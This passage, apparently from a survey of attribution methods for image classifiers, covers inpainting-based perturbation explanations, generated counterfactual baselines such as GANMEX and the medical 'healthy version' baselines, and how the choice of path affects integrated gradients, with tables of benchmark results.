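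Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, can fill removed regions even more convincingly. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used one to test a network that finds harbor seals in drone photographs. They outlined the detected seals, rather than searching for a region to remove, and had the model replace them with ice or water. In 36 of 44 photographs, the network then detected no seals, which suggests that it relied on the animals rather than their surroundings.

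Replacing seals with boats was less reliable. The model generated a believable boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the network still detected a seal in half of those. In one case, the network detected no seal in one replacement but detected one with 45 percent confidence in another that looked similar. A conclusion based on a single filling can therefore depend on chance details of the generated image.

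### When the generator restores the evidence

A good inpainter can restore the feature that the mask removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes seals only by their noses and gives a photograph a score of 0.90. If the mask covers the nose, the inpainter generates another nose from the rest of the face. The score falls only to perhaps 0.88, so the nose looks unimportant.

As with conditional sampling in tabular data, the result correctly measures information, because the rest of the face already implied a nose, but it misidentifies which pixels the classifier uses.

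In one example from Lindl and colleagues, the mask left thin traces of three rose hips along its border, and LaMa repainted the rose hips from these traces. When the mask was widened by a few pixels to cover the traces, LaMa painted background instead. But a wider mask also removes neighboring content. Across their test photographs, widening by 3 pixels improved the saliency metric from −1.77 to −1.82 (lower is better), while widening by 8 worsened it to −1.69. Widening would not help with the seal's nose either, because LaMa can infer the nose from the rest of the face. A search for a deletion region can remove the face as well, but the result then no longer shows that the nose mattered.

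Realism scores cannot detect when an inpainter puts back the content it was meant to remove. An inpainter that restored every photograph perfectly would have an almost perfect Fréchet Inception distance, even though it removed no information from the images.

Blücher and colleagues offer more reassuring evidence. When they replaced random patches, the classifier's probability for the original class stayed highest with diffusion fillings. On its own, this could mean that the diffusion model was restoring evidence for the class. But they also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Its outputs and internal activations with diffusion fillings closely matched those with the patches omitted. Omitting a patch cannot restore evidence, so restoration probably explains little of the result. The comparison covers only random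 patches, though, and a search such as FIDO's can find masks for which the generator behaves unusually.

The generator can cause the opposite error in a search for a supporting region. If it can generate a whole bird from a few feathers, the feathers look sufficient even if the classifier could not recognize the bird from them alone. The saliency metric partly avoids this error because its crop comes from the original photograph, although the crop can include pixels that the map did not mark.

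### Whether the map explains the generator

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue in *GANMEX* that FIDO's maps reflect its pre-trained generator more than the classifier. Chang and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the method can be only as good as the generator's model of the missing pixels. Covert and colleagues likewise note that the samples follow the true conditional distribution only if the generator has been trained to its optimum.

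Generators also cannot paint everything. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to paint the classifier's second-ranked class into the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest. They had to exclude classes that the model cannot draw, and they never fill more than half of an image, because beyond that the model often adds a new object. FIDO's supporting regions are usually small, so its generator often has to fill much more than half of the image.

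Some evidence suggests that the classifier still shapes the maps. Using the same generator, Chang and colleagues obtained different maps for three classifiers. For one bird, AlexNet relied more on the body, while VGG and ResNet relied more on the head. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced their inpainter with its successor, and their overall results barely changed. However, Chang and colleagues' finding is based on a few example pictures, and Agarwal and Nguyen compared two closely related generators, so the generator could still have a large influence on individual maps.

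Shih and colleagues' own remedy is to include the classifier in the generator's training, so that the generator learns to make changes that affect the classifier's output. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to choose which parts of an image a diffusion model may edit. In both cases, the generative model still determines what the changes look like.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a supporting region without using a generator. They replace the other pixels with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and one warped, recolored and partly cut out. The warped copy keeps the search from relying on colors and textures that survive blurring. No outside model can add a beak that was never in the picture, but the composite images are unrealistic, and the region is sufficient only for that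 particular mixture. How much the lack of realism matters depends on the classifier. Blücher and colleagues found that a ResNet trained with heavily altered images stayed confident in the correct class even when flat patches of color covered much of the photograph, so a generator is less useful for such a classifier.

In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) point out that a model of observed data cannot predict the effect of an intervention. An inpainter learns only from observed images, so its filling shows what usually appears in such a scene, not what the scene would look like if someone removed the object. This limits claims about the world more than claims about the classifier, because the classifier's response to a given filling can be measured directly.

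## Generated counterfactuals as baselines and as explanations

An inpainter fills a hole with content that fits the surroundings. A generative model can also alter a whole image to produce a counterfactual, which is a realistic image, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to another class. For instance, it can turn a scan with a tumor into a scan of the same patient without the tumor.

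Some researchers present a counterfactual image, or a map of how it differs from the original, as the explanation, while others use the counterfactual as the baseline for integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey call a baseline from the target class "informative" because the model's output for it is meaningful in itself.

A difference map shows what the generator changed, while integrated gradients shows how much each change affected the classifier's score. For example, a scan has one pixel in a tumor and one in the background, with values (0.9, 0.5). The classifier's tumor score is 10 times the first pixel. The generator produces the healthy version (0.4, 0.8), which removes the tumor but also brightens the background by mistake. The difference map is 0.5 for the tumor and −0.3 for the background. Integrated gradients multiplies these differences by the score's slopes, 10 and 0, and gives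 attributions of 5 and 0.

### The changed image as the explanation

A changed image can convey things that a heat map can't. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a heat map highlights the area around a cat's face for each of two similar breeds. The counterfactual image shows that longer, fluffier fur would have made the classifier choose Persian instead of Egyptian. The paper's method uses a heat map to select the region that a diffusion model may edit.

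In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) use a pretrained generator to alter attributes of faces, such as baldness, and count how often each change reverses a classifier's decision. If a classifier labels 100 faces with hair as attractive, and 30 of them lose the label when the generator makes them bald, having hair has a necessity score of 0.30. A sufficiency score measures how often adding an attribute turns a negative decision into a positive one. The generator often changes other attributes too, so a score for baldness may include some effect of apparent age.

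Other researchers compute the difference between the original image and its counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* examines why a network classified a recording of brain activity as a movement task rather than an emotion task. A GAN transforms the recording toward the emotion class, and the difference shows where more or less activity would have changed the classification.

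*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) also uses differences between medical images and their GAN counterfactuals, for conditions including tuberculosis and brain tumors. Murtaza objects that ordinary attribution maps highlight only the few features a classifier needs and leave out other visible signs of disease. A map of every sign may be more useful to a radiologist, but it can include signs that the classifier ignores.

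### GANMEX

Shih and colleagues designed GANMEX to supply baselines for questions of the form "why class A and not class B?" Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "why apple and not orange" should highlight color. An older approach applies integrated gradients to the difference between the two class scores, with an all-zero baseline. Images on the path between that baseline and the input are unlikely to resemble class B, so B's score and its gradients stay near zero and the attributions reveal little about B.

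GANMEX instead looks for the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to class B. In formal terms, it looks for the baseline x′ that minimizes

‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S_B(x′),

where R(x′) is the probability that the image is realistic and S_B(x′) is the classifier's probability for class B. Solving this separately for every image would be slow, so GANMEX trains one generator to do it:

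1. The generator receives an image and a target class, and produces a changed image.
2. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator succeeds.
3. The explained classifier, with its weights frozen, scores the changed image. The loss rises if the score for the target class is low.
4. The generator converts the changed image back to the original class. The loss rises with the difference between the result and the original.
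5. The loss also rises with the distance between the changed image and the original.

After training, one run of the generator produces a baseline, which also works with DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and other methods that need one.

Most of this procedure comes from StarGAN, an existing model for translating images between classes. Shih and colleagues replaced StarGAN's own class-recognition network with the classifier being explained (step 3) and added the distance penalty (step 5). In an experiment with colored digits, the generator without this penalty could turn a red 0 into a green 6, changing the color as well as the digit. Step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the generator can also learn to turn the green 6 back into a red 0.

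The resulting baselines were close to their inputs. For photographs of house numbers, the average distance was 3.42, compared with 5.94 for the nearest training image of the target class and 26.52 for an all-zero image.

To test the attributions, Shih and colleagues used the Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM) dataset, a set of images with objects pasted onto background scenes. They trained a classifier on four classes, which pair a pizza or a stop sign with a bedroom or a bamboo forest. When two classes share either the scene or the object, only the other part can distinguish them, so the attribution should fall there. The score is the average absolute attribution per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the differing part, so lower is better. For expected gradients, they drew baselines only from the target class.

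| Baseline for integrated gradients | Different object | Different scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Target-class training images (expected gradients) | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

(The paper also lists the nearest training image at 0.852 overall, but its separate scores of 0.850 and 1.254 imply about 1.06.)

Most of the improvement over the zero baseline comes from choosing baselines from the right class, which requires no generator. GANMEX lowers the score by another 12 percent, mainly in the comparisons between objects. When only the scene differed, even GANMEX gave slightly more attribution per pixel to the shared object than to the scene.

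Expected gradients did better on other measures. On a test of how well attributions match the effect of changing one pixel at a time, where higher is better, it scored 0.407 on handwritten digits and 0.548 on house numbers, compared with 0.280 and 0.270 for integrated gradients with GANMEX baselines.

Shih and colleagues also replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then degrade. With a zero baseline, the attribution maps still showed the digit, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. With GANMEX, the digit's shape disappeared. A generator trained without the classifier being explained failed this test, which supports including the classifier in training. But changes in the baseline also affect the result, and a generator trained separately produces the same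 baseline whatever happens to the classifier.

### Copying the evidence back

A counterfactual also makes it possible to test an attribution map by copying pixels between the two images. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, do this in five steps:

1. Train a generator for each pair of classes, independently of the classifier.
2. Translate an image into the other class, and keep the result only if the classifier gives that class a score of at least 0.8.
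3. Compute attributions with the translated image as the baseline.
4. Copy the highest-ranked pixels from the original into the translated image, and run the classifier on this hybrid.
5. Repeat with larger regions, and record how quickly the score for the original class recovers.

The final score is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better. The table shows the results for one type of network.

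| Images | Zero baseline | Counterfactual baseline | Raw difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Fruit fly synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Counterfactuals are particularly useful in the missing-shape task, where the network has to recognize that an image lacks a certain shape, such as a triangle. A counterfactual can add the missing shape, so the place where it appears can receive credit. A zero baseline did no better than a random map on this task.

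The comparison with the zero baseline isn't entirely fair. Pixels that are the same in both images can't affect the hybrid, and only maps computed from the counterfactual account for this. The raw difference between the images has the same advantage, and it did as well as integrated gradients on the three simpler tasks. Integrated gradients was better only on the synapses, where images differ in more ways that don't matter to the classifier.

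A test based on the classifier's own response is most useful for the synapses, because no expert could draw the correct region in advance. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* describes networks that predict which chemical a synapse releases, although human annotators can't reliably do so from the images. The paper also examines the visual features behind the predictions, partly to check that the networks weren't relying on irrelevant ones. With *QuAC* (2024), a later method, the same group (Funke Lab) found previously unknown visual differences between synapses.

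### Healthy versions of medical images

Doctors often already compare a patient with an imagined version of the same patient without the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues use that version as a baseline in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, first posted in August 2025. They argue that the usual baselines can themselves look like disease. For example, manometry measures pressure in the esophagus during swallowing, and some disorders appear as weak or absent pressure, so a baseline of zeros represents a severe disorder. Similarly, a dark area in a chest X-ray can mean a collapsed lung.

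Geiger and colleagues therefore require the baseline to be a clinically plausible image without the features of the disease, a property they call semantic missingness. They support this requirement with two propositions. Here f is the classifier's score, x is the patient's image, x* is its true healthy version, and S is the set of pixels where x and x* differ.

The first proposition is that with x* as the baseline, every pixel outside S gets zero attribution, and the attributions inside S sum to f(x) − f(x*). This follows from completeness and the rule that a feature at its baseline value gets no credit.

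This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the same argument works for any baseline that matches the input outside some region, whatever the classifier has learned. The definition of a perfect counterfactual also requires a neutral prediction, but the proof doesn't use that requirement. In practice, one of their generators has a target of 99 percent confidence in "healthy", so the attributions explain why the image looks diseased rather than healthy, not why it differs from a case with no information.

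The second proposition covers imperfect baselines. If b is any baseline, then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − x*‖, with C = (L/2)‖x − x*‖ + G.

Here G is the largest slope along the lines, and L limits how fast the slopes can change between nearby images. The proof compares the two lines that end at x:

1. Integrated gradients is a difference times an average slope. Changing the baseline from x* to b changes both factors.
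2. At position α, the two lines are (1 − α)‖b − x*‖ apart, so the slopes there differ by at most L(1 − α)‖b − x*‖. Averaged over the line, this is (L/2)‖b − x*‖. Multiplying by the distance from x* to x gives the first part of the bound.
3. The change in the difference itself is b − x*. Multiplying it by slopes no larger than G gives the second part.

A closer baseline therefore has a smaller maximum error, but its actual error can be larger than that of a more distant one. In the two-pixel scan, the true healthy version is (0.4, 0.5), which gives attributions of 5 and 0. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1 away but gives 4 and 0. The baseline (0.4, 0) is five times as far away but gives the correct attributions, because the classifier ignores the background.

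Geiger and colleagues tested the relationship by adding artificial tumors to healthy brain scans, so that the unaltered scans were exact counterfactuals. The attributions gradually overlapped less with the tumors as the baseline moved from the unaltered scan through the generated versions to all zeros.

### Two ways to generate a healthy version

For real patients nobody has the true healthy image, so Geiger and colleagues approximated it with two generators. One is a variational autoencoder. The search starts from its code for the patient's image and uses the classifier's gradients to adjust that code until the classifier is 99 percent confident that the decoded image is healthy, or until 50 steps have passed. The loss has no term that keeps the image close to the original, so the method relies on the starting point and early stopping for that.

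The other generator is a diffusion model trained on images labeled by diagnosis. It adds noise to the patient's image, which hides detail but keeps the coarse structure, and then removes the noise while steering toward "healthy". At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the "healthy" label, and the method exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. It then blends the result with the original wherever the change is small.

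Only the autoencoder search uses the classifier being explained, so the diffusion procedure does not guarantee that this classifier will classify the result as healthy. Shih and colleagues considered it essential to involve the classifier, because a separate generator shows how the classes differ in the data, which may not be how the classifier distinguishes them.

### Results on three medical datasets

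Geiger and colleagues evaluated the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans, each with an annotated region marking the disease. The table shows the share of total attribution that fell outside this region, so lower is better. All rows except the raw differences use integrated gradients. Rows with 50 images average over those images, as expected gradients does.

| Baseline or method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
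|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mean of all healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 50 autoencoder counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
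| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 diffusion counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Raw difference, autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Raw difference, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Counterfactual baselines had the lowest shares on all three datasets, but the size of the improvement varied. On manometry, where zero is a sign of disease, the autoencoder counterfactual reduced the share from 0.85 to 0.72. On chest X-rays, a simple blur did about as well as the autoencoder. No generator was best on all three datasets. The significance tests compared the best counterfactual variant with the best alternative, which somewhat favors counterfactuals because they had several variants to choose from.

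On brain MRI, averaging over real images scored 0.74 or 0.75, worse than the 0.65 for zeros. One likely reason is that tumors in these scans mostly appear bright, so black is a reasonable stand-in for their absence. Another person's healthy brain also differs from the patient's in shape and position, and the attribution method can assign credit to those differences all over the image. The healthy mean did even worse, at 0.83. It blurs many anatomies together, and the classifier's output on this mean image can differ from its average output on healthy scans (the Jensen gap).

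Averaging over 50 counterfactuals instead of using one changed the share by at most 0.02. The autoencoder generates all 50 from small variations of a single code, so they provide nearly the same comparison. Expected gradients usually gains more from averaging because its baselines differ widely.

Raw differences did worst on brain MRI and chest X-rays, even though the generators changed pixels more inside the annotated region than outside it. For brain scans, the average change per pixel was 3.6 times as large inside the region as outside for the autoencoder, and 5.4 times for the diffusion model. But the background is much larger than the region, so its small changes add up. If a tumor covers 2 percent of a scan and its pixels change five times as much as the others, about 91 percent of the total change lies outside it. Integrated gradients reduces this share when the classifier responds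 less to the background. The one exception was manometry, where the autoencoder's raw difference did slightly better than the counterfactual baselines on another measure of overlap, 0.33 against 0.32.

Geiger and colleagues also tested related methods. Latent Integrated Gradients compares a generated healthy image with a generated reconstruction of the patient's image, so the calculation never uses the original image. Adapted to their autoencoder, it scored 0.80 on manometry, 0.96 on chest X-rays and 0.84 on brain MRI. IG2, which constructs its own baseline and path, scored 0.88, 0.96 and 0.91.

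### What overlap with an annotation measures

Overlap with a doctor's annotation measures plausibility, which is how well an attribution map agrees with what an expert considers relevant. It doesn't measure whether the map shows what the classifier used. Suppose a network recognizes collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A correct map would highlight the tube, so it would score worse than a misleading map that highlighted the lung.

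An experiment in the same study shows that the two can diverge. Geiger and colleagues took the attribution map from the zero baseline and set everything outside the annotated region to zero, so the map had a perfect score for attribution outside the region. They then ran ablation tests, replacing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. If medically relevant maps did better on these tests, the restricted map should have been among the best, but it was not consistently among the best on any of the three datasets.

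They give two possible reasons. The classifier may use information outside the annotated region, or the replaced pixels may create strange images that lower its confidence regardless of what they show. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, and the results also changed with the replacement value. They therefore decided not to use ablation tests to judge medical relevance.

That decision is reasonable, but it means that the results on the real datasets don't directly support their claim that counterfactual baselines give more faithful attributions. The overlap scores show that the maps are more focused on the disease, but this is partly by construction, since a generator that mostly changes the tumor limits how much attribution other regions can receive. The improvement over raw differences is stronger evidence, because it comes from the classifier's slopes and suggests that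 the classifier responds to the annotated regions.

Fitting the baseline to the input isn't always an advantage either. Kavak and Wachinger ran generative models backwards to find the noise image corresponding to each photograph, and used it as the baseline. They then shuffled the noise images so that each photograph got another photograph's baseline. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, the shuffled baselines did better than the matched ones for every combination of dataset, classifier and generator. These baselines were noise rather than realistic counterfactuals, so the result doesn't contradict the medical findings, but it does show that a baseline made for a particular image needs comparing with one that wasn't.

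### Generator errors and invisible changes

An imperfect generator can leave signs of disease in place or alter features unrelated to the disease. Geiger and colleagues measured realism with a version of the Fréchet Inception distance that uses activations from the classifier being explained. Lower scores mean the generated images are more similar to real ones.

| Compared with real healthy images | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
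|---|---|---|---|
| Other healthy images | 51.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |
| Autoencoder counterfactuals | 443.2 | 388.1 | 291.1 |
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 599.1 | 348.0 | 813.7 |
| Diseased images | 1038.2 | 414.1 | 1239.8 |

The chest X-rays moved only slightly toward the healthy group, which fits their small gains in the overlap test. Yet the diffusion model's brain scans were much farther from healthy scans than the autoencoder's and gave equally focused attributions. The distance measure may favor the autoencoder, whose search uses the same classifier. Adding noise to the counterfactuals steadily worsened the overlap scores on every dataset.

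A counterfactual can also fool the classifier without changing anything a person would notice. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn that standard gradient-based searches tend to produce such adversarial examples. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 50,176 pixels a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every pixel by 0.002 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the score by about 10, although the image looks the same. With the shifted image as the baseline, each pixel gets an attribution of 0.0002. The attributions satisfy completeness, but the map is flat and uninformative.

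Goldwasser and Hooker reduce the problem by searching through a generative model's compact representation of the image instead of changing pixels directly, much as the autoencoder search does. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses the gradients of a smoother classifier trained to imitate the original. Other researchers guide the search with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Luu and colleagues object that when the two classifiers' gradients disagree strongly, the image mainly reflects what the second classifier learned, which users may mistake for what the explained classifier learned. Their method doesn't need a second classifier and discards gradients outside the region selected by the heat map. But if the heat map misses an important region, the counterfactual can't show it.

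### Cost

Counterfactual baselines require a generator trained on suitable images, and most of the computing time goes into that training. Geiger and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 30 to 65 minutes and each diffusion model in 11 to 41 hours. Producing one counterfactual took an average of about 2.5 seconds or less. Producing fifty took about the same time with the autoencoder, but up to 32 seconds with the diffusion model. GANMEX took 5 to 24 hours to train on small images, and less than a tenth of a second to produce a baseline.

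Some designs become impractical with many classes. Eckstein and colleagues' method needs a generator for each pair of classes, so six synapse classes require 15 generators, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 499,500. The classes also have to look fairly similar, since translating a mouse into a tree is unlikely to give a meaningful comparison. Even between similar classes, translation can fail for many images. Eckstein and colleagues left those images out, which is acceptable for studying how classes differ but not for a doctor who needs an explanation for every patient.

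### Features that stay the same

Counterfactual attributions are focused because most of the image stays unchanged, but the unchanged features get no credit. When an apple is compared with an orange, for example, roundness gets an attribution of zero. That is right for "why apple and not orange", but someone who reads the map as an answer to "why apple" could conclude that the classifier ignores shape.

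Features that interact cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes an apple only if the fruit is red and has a stem, and its score is x₁ × x₂, with both features equal to 1. Changing either feature to 0 produces a counterfactual, and the two counterfactuals are equally close to the original. If the generator changes the color, color gets an attribution of 1 and the stem gets 0. If it removes the stem, the attributions are reversed, even though the classifier and the original fruit are the same.

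Averaging over both counterfactuals would give each feature ½, but averaging over 50 slight variations of one of them would not, so a method meant to cover all the evidence needs counterfactuals that change different things. Another option is to change the path. Kavak and Wachinger explain that a feature with the same value at both ends can still get credit if the path moves it away from that value and back, which a straight line never does.

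## The effect of the path between baseline and input

Integrated gradients moves all features from their baseline values to their input values together, along a straight line. Many newer methods follow a different path, and often start from a different baseline too. When a method that changes both beats ordinary integrated gradients, the improvement could come from the baseline or the path.

### What the path can change

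Path methods have a long history in economics, as ways to divide a shared cost. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes them as giving each variable its marginal effect along some path between two points. Let γ(α) be a path that starts at the baseline x′ when α = 0 and reaches the input x when α = 1. The attribution of feature i is

Φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i moves. On a straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives integrated gradients.

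The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, because the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus used in the earlier proof of completeness hold for all such paths. Changing the path between the same endpoints can therefore only redistribute attribution among the features.

The path does not affect the attributions for an additive model, which sums a separate function gᵢ of each feature. The model's slope with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so feature i's attribution is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) along every path. The earlier model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ is additive, so any path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives attributions of 3 and 1.

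The path matters only when features interact, as in f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), both features equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The slope for each feature is also α, which averages ½, so each gets half the credit. If x₁ moves first instead, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
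|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁² | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| x₂ up to 2, then x₁ to 1, then x₂ back to 1 | 2 | −1 |

On a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path. For other models with two features, the difference in x₁'s attribution between two paths is the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, a measure of interaction, over the region between them. When a path goes outside the range between the baseline and input values, one feature can get more than the total attribution and the other a negative score, as in the last row.

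Axioms alone do not determine how to divide an interaction. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) notes that infinitely many multi-path methods satisfy the core axioms. The Shapley value is one of them, and here it is the average of the second and third rows of the table. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) compares methods by how they divide interactions and recommends choosing one to suit the application.

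### Splitting a method into baseline and path

Kavak and Wachinger write any path as a straight line plus a deviation:

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) + ξ(α), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

A method then consists of a rule for choosing the baseline x′ and a rule for the deviation ξ. The baseline rule is a probability distribution over baselines, and this distribution may depend on the input.

| Method | Baseline | Deviation from the straight line |
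|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | One fixed image | None |
| Expected gradients | Random training images | None |
| Blur IG | Heavily blurred copy of the input | The image gradually sharpens |
| Guided IG | One fixed image | Pixels move at different times |
| Flow-based IG | Noise image matched to the input | Curve from a generative model |

Moving faster or slower along the same line has no effect on the attributions, although it makes ξ nonzero.

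The usual argument for curved paths is that straight ones pass through unrealistic images. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a line from a zero baseline. The first part of the line lies outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. But they also show a straight line from a blurred baseline that stays inside the data. Flow-based methods run a generative model backwards from the photograph to a noise image and use the model's trajectory as the path, so they replace both the black baseline and the straight line.

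One recent proposal justifies these trajectories with optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another while minimizing a measure of total movement. Kavak and Wachinger point out that when this measure uses squared distance, the optimal path between each matched pair of points is a straight line. A perfect version of the method would therefore be ordinary integrated gradients with a different baseline.

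### How much generated paths contribute

To measure the two effects separately, Kavak and Wachinger changed one part at a time. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 photographs of pets and 1,020 of flowers, with two classifiers for each dataset. One generator was a flow model with fairly straight trajectories, and the other was a diffusion model with more curved ones. They took these steps:

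1. Compute attributions along the generator's full path.
2. Keep both endpoints but replace the path with a straight line.
3. Shuffle the noise images among the photographs, as described earlier.
4. Replace the generator's noise with an independent draw of Gaussian noise.

The table shows averages over the six combinations of dataset and classifier, with the removal and restoration scores described earlier.

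| Baseline | Path | Removal score (lower is better) | Restoration score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Flow model's noise | Generated | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Flow model's noise | Straight | 0.137 | 0.333 |
| Flow model's noise, shuffled | Straight | 0.125 | 0.342 |
| Diffusion model's noise | Generated | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Diffusion model's noise | Straight | 0.137 | 0.334 |
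| Diffusion model's noise, shuffled | Straight | 0.127 | 0.342 |
| Gaussian noise | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |

Changing the baseline accounts for more than 99 percent of the flow model's improvement over a black image on the removal score, and 96 percent on the restoration score. The diffusion model's curve made both scores worse, reducing the removal gain by about 15 percent. Shuffled baselines beat matched ones on the removal test. Across both generators and nine measures, they were significantly better in 33 of 96 comparisons and significantly worse in 7.

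The average-color filling in these tests may exaggerate the benefit of replacing black with noise. The comparison between curved and straight paths avoids this problem because both start from the same noise image. But all of these paths used about 100 steps, and a strongly curved path may need more for an accurate integral.

Kavak and Wachinger's results for the flow model are more mixed than their conclusion that generative paths are unnecessary might suggest. The straight line was significantly better in 10 of 48 comparisons, the generated path in 13, and the rest showed no clear difference. With the diffusion model, the straight line was better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. This is good evidence that generated paths offer no consistent benefit, but it does not show that they are always worse.

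Averaging over paths that change the pixels in different orders can help, much as the Shapley value averages over orders to account for interactions. Kavak and Wachinger compared 16 paths from a single noise image with 16 noise baselines. Along each path, every pixel moves toward its final value in random steps, so the order in which pixels change varies. Averaging over these paths improved the removal score from 0.127 to 0.099 and the restoration score from 0.347 to 0.417, roughly three-quarters and two-thirds of the gain from 16 separate baselines. Nine short paths, which together used about as many gradients as one straight line, gave 0.114 and 0.398 but did worse on the other seven measures.

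Kavak and Wachinger found a similar pattern in published results for DiffIG, a method that uses a diffusion model to steer random paths. With the steering turned off, DiffIG still reached 96 to 99 percent of the best score. Another method, DDPath, averages the gradients along its path without multiplying them by the distance moved at each step. For f(x) = x with a baseline of 0 and an input of ½, its published algorithm gives an attribution of 1, although the output rises by ½.

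*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes two methods whose paths pass through the compact codes of a variational autoencoder. Both were tested with a black baseline on three datasets and three classifiers. One beat ordinary integrated gradients in three of the nine settings and the other in two, so neither gave a consistent improvement.

### Guided paths

A path can also depend on the classifier without using a generative model. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues argue that the straight line collects noise because it changes irrelevant pixels where their slopes happen to be large. At each step, their method moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes, typically the lowest 10 percent, toward their final values. Completeness still holds because the endpoints stay the same.

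When a path method moves the feature with the smallest slope first, a small change in the baseline can greatly change the attributions. Consider the product x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the slopes are equal, so both features move together and each receives ½. From (0.1, 0), the slope is 0 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the method moves x₁ all the way to 1 first, and x₂ gets all the credit. From (0, 0.1), x₁ gets all the credit. The straight-line path is much less sensitive, giving 0.45 to x₁ and 0.55 to x₂ from (0.1, 0), and the reverse from (0, 0.1).

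Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the path with several baselines by measuring how well attributions picked out regions that people marked. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Images and path | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random images, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, straight | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet, guided | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Retina scans, straight | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
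| Retina scans, guided | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina scans, guided with 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

On ImageNet, the guided path helped with every baseline. On the retina scans, it did much worse than a straight line until the researchers added anchors, points where the path must return to that line. The best path therefore depends on the images as well as the baseline.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

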